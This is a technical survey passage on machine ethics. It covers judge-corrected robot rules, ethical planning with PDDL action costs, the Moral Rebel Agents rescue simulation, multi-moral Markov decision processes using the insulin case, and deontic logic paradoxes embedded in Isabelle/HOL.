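Dargasz placed the robot in the bridge dilemma 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off. When people in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed someone off 456 times and made 761 successful rescues. When that chance was 30%, it pushed someone off 450 times and made 413 rescues. Dargasz argues that the drop in rescues doesn't show worse ethical performance, because the robot should be assessed by its reasons and not by its results. This is hard to accept if the odds reflect the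 real world, and Dargasz agrees that in that case they should influence the judge.

They could also influence the robot through rules whose conclusions are rankings. If some safe movement still leaves a good enough chance of rescue, not pushing would rank first; otherwise, rescuing would. Dargasz thinks the judge, not the programmer, should decide what chance is good enough, and prefers stating that threshold in a rule to hiding it in a score.

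The judge has to give a reason for a correction, not just approve or disapprove, so other people can dispute that reason. The robot then applies the resulting rule wherever the same facts hold, so they can also look for cases where the rule gives a bad result. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and starting the robot with reasons that many ethical theories share, and warns against simply adopting public opinion. These measures might better inform the judge's opinion, but the ranking would still need a justification beyond the fact that the judge chose it.

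### Corrections that form a cycle

Human judges may also contradict themselves or each other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent corrections to future research, and the judge in the experiments was a program that used one fixed order.

A group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose three people correct the robot by majority vote. The first ranks life highest, then property, then honesty. The second ranks property highest, then honesty, then life, and the third ranks honesty highest, then life, then property. Two of the three therefore put life above property, two put property above honesty, and two put honesty above life. Dargasz's procedure also adds every ranking that follows from those already present, so each duty ends up both above and below each of the others.

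In the bridge example, two opposite corrections are enough to rank each rule above the other. Horty's logic doesn't allow such an order, but the published procedure only adds rankings and never checks for cycles or removes them. If we apply Horty's definitions anyway, each rule defeats the other, and the only proper scenario is the empty one. (The two papers on the robot word the definition of defeat slightly differently, and on a literal reading there is no proper scenario.) Neither duty then binds the robot when the two conflict, so it may carry on with its delivery, even if that means pushing one person off the bridge and leaving the other to drown.

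Further corrections would not help. The robot ranks a corrected rule above the rules it was acting on. In an empty scenario it wasn't acting on any rules, so the robot adds nothing to the order.

A single judge with a consistent view can cause the same problem. For example, she might rank not pushing above rescuing when the robot has so far learned only the rule against pushing.

1. Someone is on the bridge, and someone else is in the water right beside the robot. It could pull them out without going near the bridge, but it walks on. The judge tells it that it should have rescued them. The robot adds the rescue rule and ranks it above the rule against pushing, although the two duties did not conflict and the judge never compared them.
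2. Later the duties do conflict. The robot follows its ranking and pushes someone off the bridge. The judge tells it that it should not have done so, and the robot adds the opposite ranking.

The robot could avoid this by ranking a corrected rule only above rules that conflict with it at the time. That would not help when judges really disagree. The robot could also delete an old ranking whenever a new correction contradicts it, but then its verdict would depend on which judge corrected it last.

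## Planners that search under ethical rules

Double effect and the other ethical principles are tests applied to a plan. An ordinary planner can supply the plan, but it searches only for a way to reach the goal. If the plan fails the test, the agent still needs another. Generating plans and testing them one at a time soon becomes impractical, because an agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ sequences, and testing even one long plan can be slow. Some researchers therefore write ethical rules into the planning problem, so that the planner takes them into account as it searches.

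### From ethical rules to action costs

Martin Jedwabny developed a method of this kind in a 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Montpellier. It builds on the *ethical rule*, which *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2021) proposed. A rule attaches a good or bad *feature*, such as dishonesty, to a plan under certain conditions, and the modeller ranks the features by importance. A program then translates the rules into *soft goals*, which a planner should achieve if it can but may give up for a penalty. Anna's goals of being at lunch and at the hospital were hard goals, so no plan existed. If they were soft, a planner could return a plan that gives up lunch.

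Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020), in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, use the example of a self-driving car that has to get its passengers to a hospital as fast as possible. It can take a highway with a toll or a slow side road. Suppose the passengers have no money, so the car can use the highway only by dodging the toll. Jedwabny's extension of PDDL for ethical rules is called PDDL-Ethical. With the rules in plain notation instead, the problem looks like this:

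```
(:action take-highway
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (at-home)
  :effect (and (not (at-home)) (at-hospital) (dodged-toll)))

(:action take-side-road
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (at-home)
  :effect (and (not (at-home)) (at-hospital) (late)))

goal:    (at-hospital)

rule 1:  if late and urgent   bad feature "neglect",     rank 2 (higher)
rule 2:  if dodged-toll       bad feature "dishonesty",  rank 1 (lower)
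```

Many planners can't read soft goals. According to Planning.wiki's *The Fast Downward Planning System*, Fast Downward, on which most modern planners are based, accepts costs on actions but not preferences between goals. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2014) gives a general way round this. For each soft goal, the translation adds one action that the planner can use only if the plan has achieved the goal, and another that it can use only if the plan has not. The second action carries a cost. Applied to the toll example, the method adds the following:

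```
(:action finish
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (travelling)
  :effect (and (not (travelling)) (settling)))

(:action neglect-avoided
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (settling) (not (and (late) (urgent))))
  :effect (neglect-settled))

(:action neglect-incurred
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (settling) (late) (urgent))
  :effect (and (neglect-settled) (increase (total-cost) 2)))

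goal:    (and (at-hospital) (neglect-settled) (dishonesty-settled))
metric:  minimise total-cost
```

Dishonesty gets a similar pair of actions, with a penalty of 1. The two driving actions also need "travelling" as a precondition, so the car cannot drive any further once the counting of penalties has begun. If a passenger urgently needs treatment, the side road leads to "neglect-incurred" and a total of 2, while the highway leads to "dishonesty-incurred" and a total of 1, so the planner chooses the highway. If no passenger urgently needs treatment, the side road has a total of 0 and the planner chooses it.

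The translation doesn't change which plans are possible. Any plan that gets the car to the hospital can be completed, because exactly one action of each pair is available at the end. Conversely, deleting "finish" and everything after it leaves a working plan for the original problem, since the added actions don't move the car. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* also proves that the order of plans by cost matches their order by utility. In practice, the settling actions need a fixed order. With ten features, a planner could otherwise waste time trying the same ten settling actions in 3,628,800 different orders.

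### Do the costs preserve a strict ranking?

The numbers reflect the ranks only if the modeller chooses them carefully. The proof shows only that the translation preserves the numbers. Suppose taking the highway would also involve speeding and driving on the hard shoulder, each a separate bad feature of rank 1. The highway's total is now 3 and the side road's is still 2, so the planner takes the side road, which has the lower total, and neglects the patient. Under a strict ranking it would take the highway, because avoiding neglect comes first.

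As with any weights that imitate a ranking, the cost of a feature must exceed the total cost of all the lower-ranked features that a plan could incur. This is easy here because the planner counts each feature only once, however often the car speeds. If no rank contains more than n features, costs of 1, n + 1, (n + 1)² and so on, from the lowest rank up, are enough. For example, five ranks with two features each would have costs of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81.

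If fuel or travel time is added to the same total, every ethical cost must exceed the most that any plan could save on fuel and time. Otherwise, the car may dodge the toll on a leisure trip to save a few minutes. The planner must also find a plan with the lowest possible total. Many planners save time by stopping at a plan with a reasonably low total, but that plan may incur a high-ranked feature that another plan would have avoided.

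Whoever supplies the rules decides what counts as a feature, when each feature applies and how it ranks. They also have to make sure the actions record the relevant facts, such as the dodged toll.

### Rules drafted by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes time, and the right rules vary with the situation. *Principles2Plan*, a prototype by Tammy Zhong, Yang Song and Maurice Pagnucco, uses a language model to draft them. The user uploads the two PDDL files, describes the starting state and any assumptions, and names general principles, such as privacy or beneficence (doing good). The model generates rules in English, with an explanation for each. The user can add, delete or rewrite rules before giving each feature an importance from 1 to 5.

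The model next writes the rules in PDDL-Ethical, and the user checks the code. Jedwabny's translation turns it into ordinary PDDL with action costs. Fast Downward then produces one plan with the rules and one without, and the user compares them. If the plans are the same, either the plan without the rules was already acceptable or the code doesn't express what the user meant.

The prototype comes with examples from driving, care of the elderly and firefighting. Zhong and colleagues point out that the same principle can support opposite actions. A passenger's urgent need for a doctor may justify an unauthorised shortcut, but on a leisure trip the car should probably keep to the traffic rules. Someone has to notice that urgency makes the difference and write it into the rule, as in the toll example.

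Zhong and colleagues had already tested the pipeline with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. According to *Machine Ethics*, their research group's web page, the test used nine scenarios in the three domains. The generated rules scored an average of 0.82 out of 1 on Sentence-BERT, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". The model dates from early 2025 and is no longer a leading one, so newer models would probably do better.

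A better score would still leave some doubt about the rules, because similar sentences can give opposite instructions. "Tell the patient about the diagnosis" and "do not tell the patient about the diagnosis" share nearly all their words. The user therefore has to check the rules and then whether the code matches them. Zhong and colleagues recognise that their intended users, such as experts in elderly care, are unlikely to know PDDL. These users can judge the English rules but may have to trust the code that the planner uses.

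*Principles2Plan* also doesn't state what costs the importance levels become. If the levels are used directly as costs, and a nurse rates "deceives the patient" 5 and "causes a short delay" 1, the planner can still choose deception, which counts as being as bad as five kinds of delay, each rated 1.

### Assigned rescues, other victims and hazards

Jedwabny's method settles the whole plan in advance, but an agent may encounter new obligations while carrying it out. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) studied this in *Moral Rebel Agents* with a simulated rescue vehicle. A user assigns the vehicle one victim to rescue, but other people nearby also need rescuing, and a norm forbids entering hazardous areas, such as those on fire. Every victim has a deadline. The vehicle can carry two people at a time and must deliver them to a safe haven.

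All five of their agents use the same hierarchical task network planner, which breaks a large task such as "rescue John" into smaller ones such as driving to him and picking him up. The agents differ in when they may change the remaining steps. Three of them consider detours to other victims and compare states by their utility:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

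In an example from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, the user assigns the vehicle to rescue John. The direct route to him crosses hazards. Sheila is close enough for a detour, but John will die if the vehicle goes to her first. Max can wait until the vehicle has reached John. The table's last column gives the share of assigned victims rescued in the experiment when hazards did not slow the vehicle.

| Agent | How it decides | In the example | Assigned victims rescued |
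|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Follows the assignment and ignores everything else | Crosses the hazards towards John | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Makes a detour if it increases utility | Crosses the hazards to reach Sheila; John dies | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Follows the assignment but avoids hazards | Takes a longer, clear route and rescues John | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Avoids hazards and makes a detour if it increases utility | Takes a clear route to Sheila; John dies | 50.7% |
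| Dutiful | As above, but only if it can still complete the assignment | Takes the clear route to John, then picks up Max | 81.1% |

The experiment used 1,000 random scenarios, each with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 × 4 cells on a 20 × 20 grid. Agents had to pick up victims within 45 time units and considered detours only to people within five cells. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on every scenario twice. In one set of runs, a move into a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took one but still broke the norm.

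When hazards slowed the vehicle, the amoral agent rescued 72.6% of its assigned victims, compared with 81.3% for the deontic agent and 81.2% for the dutiful one. Its shorter routes through hazards often took longer than the detours around them. The utilitarian agent completed the fewest assignments and broke the norm most often. The dutiful agent rescued the most people on average. The three agents that avoid hazards never broke the norm in either set of runs. Without the delay, the dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.540 people and the utilitarian-deontic agent 1.361.

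Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping a commitment is a separate part of moral decision-making, which combining utility with norms does not provide. The comparison between the last two agents supports this, but the experiment is weaker evidence about utilitarianism, because the utilitarian agent compares its present state with the state in which it has just picked up the extra victim. If Sheila is five clear cells away, the detour adds 50 for carrying her and subtracts 5 for time, a gain of 45. John is still alive when she is picked up, so his death isn't counted even if the detour has made it unavoidable. The utilitarian principle that Lindner and colleagues formalised compares final states, so an agent that followed it would count John's death and, other things being equal, would never choose to rescue fewer people than the dutiful agent.

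The norm against hazards also left some victims unrescued. Without the delay, the amoral agent rescued every assigned victim, as expected, because no two cells are more than 38 steps apart. The deontic and dutiful agents failed to rescue about 19%. Five hazard zones cover at most 80 of the 400 cells, which is 20% of the grid, or slightly less if some overlap, so the unrescued victims were probably those inside a zone. The agents left them there although going in would have taken no extra time.

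The designers answered a serious moral question, whether a rescuer should enter a burning building to save someone, by writing the norm without exceptions. In effect, the dutiful agent ranks the norm first, its assigned victim second and everyone else third. The user puts John before Sheila just by naming him, and the designers chose the numbers in the utility formula. The rules for changing a plan refer directly to victims and hazard zones, so a dutiful agent for another kind of work would need new rules.

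### Planning with several moral theories

In the rescue experiment, each action has one known result. When results are uncertain, planners usually maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) object that this puts every outcome on a single scale. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which doesn't match most people's intuitions. They also wanted a planner that could handle disagreement about which moral theory is correct.

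Their *Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process* has eight parts, written ⟨S, A, P, s₀, H, M, C, L⟩:

- S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and s₀ is the starting state.
- P gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another.
- H is the horizon, or number of steps.
- M is the set of moral theories, such as utilitarianism or an absolute ban on stealing.
- C is the set of moral considerations. Each specifies the information a theory needs, such as people's welfare, and how to combine it across uncertain outcomes.
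- L ranks the theories. A lower number means a higher priority, and theories may share a number, which makes the ranking *weak*.

Theories can differ in how they combine possible outcomes. Utilitarianism takes the expected value, whereas under an absolute ban on stealing, any chance of stealing counts as a violation. Since the agent can't be sure what will happen, it also needs a *policy* instead of a fixed plan. A policy gives an action for each state at each time.

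Kolker and colleagues compare policies by adapting the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of *hypothetical retrospection*, in which a decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was defensible given what they knew at the time. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it can later be criticised for passing up the chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, the same criticism doesn't apply, because the risk was worth taking.

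In the formal version, each possible outcome of a policy provides an argument for that policy. An outcome of another policy *attacks* this argument, according to a given theory, if two conditions hold:

1. The other outcome is better by that theory.
2. The other policy was also expected to be better by that theory before anyone acted.

A theory cannot attack a policy in favour of an alternative if a higher-ranked theory prefers the original policy. The *non-acceptability* of a policy is the sum of the probabilities of its attacked outcomes, counting each outcome once for every theory that attacks it. The planner picks a policy with the lowest non-acceptability, even if every policy's total is above zero, a case that Kolker and colleagues call a moral dilemma. By contrast, they note that an earlier framework by Svegliato and colleagues, which treats a moral principle as a strict constraint,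 may return no policy.

### Stealing insulin

The test case comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will probably die without more. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it.

In a simple version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that he and Carla both live, a 15% chance that only he dies, a 15% chance that only she dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

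Suppose Hal considers only these two policies and two theories, utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing. If he waits, there is a 0.84 probability that he dies and utilitarianism attacks his decision, because stealing had better prospects and might have saved both of them. If he steals, the ban attacks his decision whatever happens, so the probability of an attack is 1.

| Ranking | Non-acceptability of waiting | Non-acceptability of stealing | Verdict |
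|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism first | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| Ban on stealing first | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| Equal | 0.84 | 1 | Wait |

(The printed formula counts every attacking argument separately. This would raise the 1 in the table to 3, but the verdicts would be the same.)

The last row shows a weakness of the method, which measures how likely each policy is to deserve criticism but not how serious the criticism is. If a death counted as −1,000 instead of −10, every number in the table would stay the same. Under this method, Hal should accept an 84% chance of dying to avoid a theft, because the theft is certain and his death is not. Ranking the theories equally gives a theft the same weight as an equally likely death, even though the ranking may look neutral.

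For larger problems, the planner first finds policies worth comparing. It starts from s₀ with estimates of how well each moral consideration can be satisfied, explores promising states and updates the estimates as it goes. It discards a policy if another is at least as good on every consideration and better on one. It does not use the ranking of the theories at this stage. The planner then works out the possible outcomes of the remaining policies and compares them using the attacks described above.

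Kolker and colleagues tested it on a longer version of the insulin case, with a delivery due in 200 minutes and a decision every ten. Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each step without insulin, so he will almost certainly die if he waits at home. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 20% chance of being arrested. Once inside, he has to search for the insulin and can leave money for it. A large sum has a 70% chance of covering the cost and a small sum has a 10% chance. Carla has a 10% chance of dying in each step without her insulin, which Hal replaces after his delivery arrives. This version uses separate theories for Hal's welfare and Carla's.

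| Theories and ranks | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, with a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both equal, with a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

The 0.109 in the first row seems to come from outcomes in which Carla dies. Kolker and colleagues think it is likely to reflect outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway, but under their definitions Hal's own theory can't attack stealing, because stealing is the best policy for him. The figure is also close to Carla's chance of dying, which is about 11% if a death still counts as −10, and it falls to 0 when Hal's welfare ranks first and blocks attacks based on Carla's.

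The other figures fit this reading. Adding the ban on stealing raises the total by 0.128, which is the chance that Hal avoids arrest and survives two steps (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4). This is presumably how often he lives long enough to steal anything, and it explains why the ban carries less weight here than in the simple version, where the theft was certain. If he leaves the large sum, it fails to cover the cost 30% of the time, which adds only 0.3 × 0.128, or about 0.038, to the original 0.109. (The published results list Carla's welfare at a lower rank in this last run, but 0.147 is what equal ranks would give, so this seems to be a slip.)

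The planner can also pursue an ordinary goal within a budget, which Kolker and colleagues describe as "the cost an agent is willing to spend on morality". They made getting insulin Hal's goal, gave each step a cost of 1 and set the budget at 18.5. The planner chose the policy that was best for Carla among those within the budget. Its non-acceptability was 0 even with the ban on stealing, although someone could still object to the theft. Waiting for the delivery takes 20 steps, so the planner had already discarded that option as over budget, and no remaining policy avoided stealing altogether.

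Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. But the problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner had to explore 243 of them in the runs without a budget. The number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the planner compares the outcomes of every remaining policy. Kolker and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

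The "stakeholders", meaning the owners, regulators or affected people who must approve a system before its use, have to choose the ethical theories and rank them. Somebody also has to estimate the probabilities. In the insulin case, Hal and Carla are both affected, and each has a reason to want their own welfare ranked first.

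## Obligations inside a proof assistant

A planner can represent obligations as costs or ranks without defining "ought", but before a proof assistant can check a moral argument, someone has to define "ought" and specify which inferences it allows. Deontic logics provide these definitions and rules. They differ most over conflicts between obligations and over what someone ought to do after breaking one.

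### Why standard deontic logic rules out dilemmas

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, writes O p for "it is obligatory that p" and P p for "it is permitted that p". P p is defined as ¬O¬p, "it is not obligatory that not-p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains these operators using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. Some worlds are acceptable, meaning roughly that everyone in them does what they ought. O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and P p is true if p holds in at least one.

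Besides ordinary logic, a proof in this system can use three principles:

- K: if O(p → q) and O p, then O q.
- D: if O p, then P p.
- Necessitation: if p is a logical truth, then O p.

D holds because the system assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world. It also makes conflicting obligations contradictory:

1. O p (premise)
2. O¬p (premise)
3. P p (from 1, by D)
4. ¬O¬p (from 3, by the definition of P)

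Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. In terms of worlds, p would have to be both true and false in some acceptable world.

Anna's obligations to go to lunch and to drive her mother to hospital don't have the form "p" and "not-p". But if the modeller adds that she can't do both, she misses lunch in every world in which she drives to the hospital. The obligation to drive then implies an obligation not to go to lunch, and the same proof applies. So standard deontic logic excludes every moral dilemma.

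Someone who believes in dilemmas might simply drop D. The contradiction disappears, but the other two principles still allow this proof, in which q can be any statement at all:

1. O p (premise)
2. O¬p (premise)
3. O(¬p → (p → q)) (by necessitation, since the part in brackets is a logical truth)
4. O(p → q) (from 2 and 3, by K)
5. O q (from 1 and 4, by K)

If Anna has conflicting obligations, she therefore ought to burn down the restaurant, a result called deontic explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that everything also becomes forbidden, because q could also be "Anna does not burn down the restaurant". Without D there may be no acceptable worlds, and then any statement is trivially true in all of them.

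Letting a proof join two obligations into one only when they are compatible is not a sufficient repair, for a reason that goes back to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose Anna ought to go to lunch and also ought not to go. From the first obligation, it seems to follow that she ought to go to lunch or burn down the restaurant. This weaker obligation is compatible with the obligation not to go to lunch, so a proof may join them, and she can meet both only by burning down the restaurant. Van der Torre and Tan block this by dividing a proof into two phases, where obligations may be joined in the first and weakened only in the second.

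### Chisholm's paradox

Standard deontic logic also has trouble when there is no dilemma and someone merely fails to do what he ought. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The third sentence states a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that applies when somebody has broken another. The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the rest. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", there are three obvious ways to write them in standard deontic logic:

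| Sentence | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O g | O g | O g |
| 2 | O(g → t) | O(g → t) | g → O t |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | O(¬g → ¬t) | ¬g → O¬t |
| 4 | ¬g | ¬g | ¬g |
| Result | contradiction | 3 follows from 1 | 2 follows from 4 |

In the first attempt, sentences 1 and 2 give Ot by K, and sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t. The other two attempts fail because the arrow counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is automatically true in all of them. Once he has stayed at home, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" is automatically true, but so is "if he goes, he ought to rob them".

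Dropping D doesn't fix the first attempt either. Jones would still have two contradictory obligations, and hence every obligation, even though he has only stayed at home. In the Internet Encyclopedia's version, which is about a broken promise, it also follows that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

### Ranking worlds from better to worse

Most logicians concluded that conditional obligation needs its own operator. O(q / p) means "q is obligatory, given p". In an approach that Bengt Hansson introduced in 1969 and Lennart Åqvist developed, this formula is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. q is unconditionally obligatory if it holds in all the best worlds overall.

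For Jones, the modeller could rank the worlds like this:

| Rank | Jones | Tells them he is coming? |
|---|---|---|
| Best | goes | yes |
| Second | stays | no |
| Third | goes | no |
| Worst | stays | yes |

He goes in the best world, so sentence 1 is true. He tells them in the best world where he goes and doesn't tell them in the best world where he stays, so sentences 2 and 3 are true. Sentence 4 is a fact about the actual world. All four are true together, and changing the ranking or the actual world can make any one of them false while the others stay true.

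On this approach, though, Jones's unconditional obligation is still to tell his neighbours he is coming, even while he sits at home. He would have the opposite obligation under *factual detachment*, the rule that if p is true and q is obligatory given p, then q is obligatory. This rule is invalid in Åqvist's logic, for good reason. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. With factual detachment, the mere fact that he is going to kill her would oblige him to kill her gently, although he could still refrain. But a conditional obligation isn't much use if nobody can ever act on it, so many defenders of this approach accept detachment once the condition holds and nothing can change it.

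How the approach treats a moral dilemma depends on what "best" means. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, compare three definitions:

- *Optimal*: a best world is at least as good as every other world that meets the condition.
- *Maximal*: a best world is one that no other such world beats.
- *Lewis's rule*, after the philosopher David Lewis, does without best worlds. Something is obligatory if it holds in some world that meets the condition and in every such world at least as good as that one.

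In Sophie's choice, suppose that saving either child is better than letting both die, but that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. The three definitions then give her different obligations:

| Is it obligatory to … | Optimal | Maximal | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| save the first child? | yes | no | yes |
| save the second child? | yes | no | yes |
| save one or the other? | yes | yes | yes |
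| let both die? | yes | no | no |

No world is optimal here, so under the optimal definition everything is obligatory, including letting both children die. The maximal definition fits the view that her dilemma isn't genuine. Under Lewis's rule, the dilemma is genuine and there is no deontic explosion. But the rule gives up agglomeration, as Bernard Williams was willing to do, since she ought to save each child but has no obligation to save both. If the two rescues tie instead, then under all three definitions she ought only to save one or the other.

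Åqvist's basic system, E, uses best worlds but doesn't guarantee that there are any. Two conflicting obligations in the same circumstances are therefore consistent in E, but they make everything obligatory in those circumstances. His stronger systems, F and G, assume that every possible condition has best worlds, which rules out conflicts. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, also works without best worlds. His weak logic P, which places no restrictions on the ranking of worlds, allows conflicts. If the ranking is reflexive and transitive and any two worlds are comparable, the result is standard deontic logic.

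### Carmo and Jones's alternative

In 1997, José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a logic that uses a function called ob, rather than a ranking, to list what is obligatory in each set of circumstances. The logic also has two kinds of unconditional obligation. *Ideal* obligations depend on what the agent could have done, and *actual* ones on what remains possible given what the agent has decided. In the example of Jones and his neighbours, Jones has an ideal obligation to go and tell them. Now that he has firmly decided to stay, he has an actual obligation not to tell them. The two obligations don't contradict each other because they use different operators.

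The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it's unclear which kind of obligation should guide Jones's actions. They can't both guide him, because he can't meet both.

In the 1997 version, any two obligations in the same circumstances combine into one, and nothing impossible is obligatory, so conflicts are contradictory. A later version combines only compatible obligations. Anna can then have an obligation to go to lunch and an obligation not to. But three other conditions on ob cause trouble:

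- *Equivalence*: if two statements are true in the same cases within the circumstances, then either both are obligatory there or neither is.
- *Widening*: if something is obligatory in narrow circumstances, then in wider ones it is obligatory that it be true or that the narrow circumstances not hold.
- *Narrowing*: an obligation survives in narrower circumstances as long as the agent can still meet it.

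Kjos-Hanssen (2020) proves in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* that, under these three conditions, anyone who breaks one obligation acquires an absurd set of new ones. Suppose Jones might burn down his neighbours' barn whether or not he goes to help them.

1. Jones ought to go.
2. Consider only the cases in which he goes or leaves the barn alone. By narrowing, he still ought to go.
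3. The only cases left out are those in which he stays and burns the barn. By widening, he ought to go or burn the barn.
4. Consider only the cases in which he stays. By narrowing, he ought to go or burn the barn.
5. In those cases, this comes to the same thing as burning the barn. By equivalence, he ought to burn it.

So this logic can't handle moral dilemmas well either. If Anna ought to go to lunch and ought not to, the same proof shows that she ought to burn a barn if she goes and ought to burn it if she stays away. The conditions on ob then imply that she ought to burn it in any case. The explosion is slightly milder than in standard deontic logic, because it creates obligations only to do what is possible whether or not she goes.

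Carmo and Jones revised their logic again in 2022. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) found a related problem in the new version and checked the results with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose that if James's exam grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. In both cases the grade ought to be "A or C". The logic implies that "A or C" is also obligatory when all four grades are possible and, by narrowing, that it stays obligatory when an A is out of reach. So if James can only get B, C or D, he ought to get a C. Under Åqvist's approach he ought to get a B, because it rejects narrowing. "A or C" was obligatory only because A was the best grade, and without an A the best grade is B.

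The same paper classifies every finite model of the strongest 1997 system, in which any two obligations combine. At most one possible world in such a model is forbidden, and the only nontrivial duty is to avoid that world. Few real duties are like that, since people can usually break them in more than one way.

### Defining "ought" in Isabelle/HOL

Isabelle/HOL has no built-in operator for obligation, and writing a new theorem prover for every deontic logic would take a lot of work. The LogiKEy project of Benzmüller and colleagues avoids this by defining each logic inside higher-order logic (the "HOL" in the name), which can describe functions and sets. They call the method a *shallow semantical embedding*. For Åqvist's system E, it takes about 30 lines. The main ones, in slightly simplified notation, are:

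```
typedecl i
type_synonym σ = "i ⇒ bool"
consts R :: "i ⇒ i ⇒ bool"

¬φ         ≡  λw. ¬(φ w)
opt φ      ≡  λv. φ v ∧ (∀x. φ x ⟶ R v x)
O(ψ / φ)   ≡  λw. ∀v. opt φ v ⟶ ψ v
valid φ    ≡  ∀w. φ w
```

In plain English:

- There is a type i, whose members are possible worlds.
- A formula is a function that returns "true" or "false" for each world. This amounts to the set of worlds in which the formula is true.
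- R v x means that world v is at least as good as world x. The code assumes nothing else about R.
- "Not φ" is true in exactly the worlds where φ is false. ("λw" introduces a function that takes a world w.)
- "opt φ" is the set of optimal φ-worlds.
- "ψ is obligatory, given φ" is true if every optimal φ-world is also a ψ-world.
- A formula is valid if it is true in every world.

With these definitions, "given that he stays, Jones ought not to tell them" means that he doesn't tell them in any optimal world in which he stays. This is an ordinary statement about sets, so Sledgehammer can search for a proof of it and Nitpick for a counterexample, although neither has special rules for obligation.

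The definitions might still fail to match the logic they are supposed to represent. An embedding is *faithful* if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Isabelle then can't prove anything about obligation that isn't valid in the original logic. Benzmüller and colleagues proved by hand that their embedding of system E is faithful. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) gives a proof for a version of Carmo and Jones's logic. That version includes equivalence, widening and narrowing, so a faithful embedding of it has to reproduce the obligation to burn the barn.

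A proof on paper that an embedding is faithful to its logic doesn't rule out a typing error in the code, so the LogiKEy method includes testing on known examples. More recent work moves the proof into the proof assistant. The user defines the logic a second time in a *deep* embedding, which represents formulas as data and uses a separate function to evaluate them. Isabelle can then prove, by induction on how formulas are built, that the two versions always agree. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) automates this for propositional modal logic, the family that includes standard deontic logic, and *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends it to formulas with "all" and "some".

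### The working cycle

With an embedding in place, a user writes some axioms and uses Nitpick to look for a model, which would show that the axioms are consistent. She then uses Sledgehammer to look for proofs of the conclusions she expects, and Nitpick to look for counterexamples to the ones she doesn't want. If the results are wrong, she changes the axioms or the logic and starts again.

Benzmüller and colleagues demonstrate this with European data protection law. A company ought to process personal data lawfully. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it ought to erase them. Under an agreement with the customer, the company ought to keep the data if it has processed them lawfully. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. These four statements have the same structure as Chisholm's four sentences.

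In standard deontic logic, Nitpick found no model of the axioms. It might have missed one, but a theorem prover then derived a contradiction from the axioms within milliseconds. The prover also derived an obligation to kill a woman named Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. The researchers then rewrote the same rules as conditional obligations in system E. Nitpick found a model of the new version and a counterexample to the obligation to kill Mary, and Sledgehammer found no contradiction before it timed out.

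In system E, Peter's data pose the same problem as Jones's phone call. In the best worlds, the company processes the data lawfully and therefore keeps them, so its unconditional obligation is to keep them. To derive the obligation that the law imposes here, the user has to ask what is obligatory given that the processing was unlawful.

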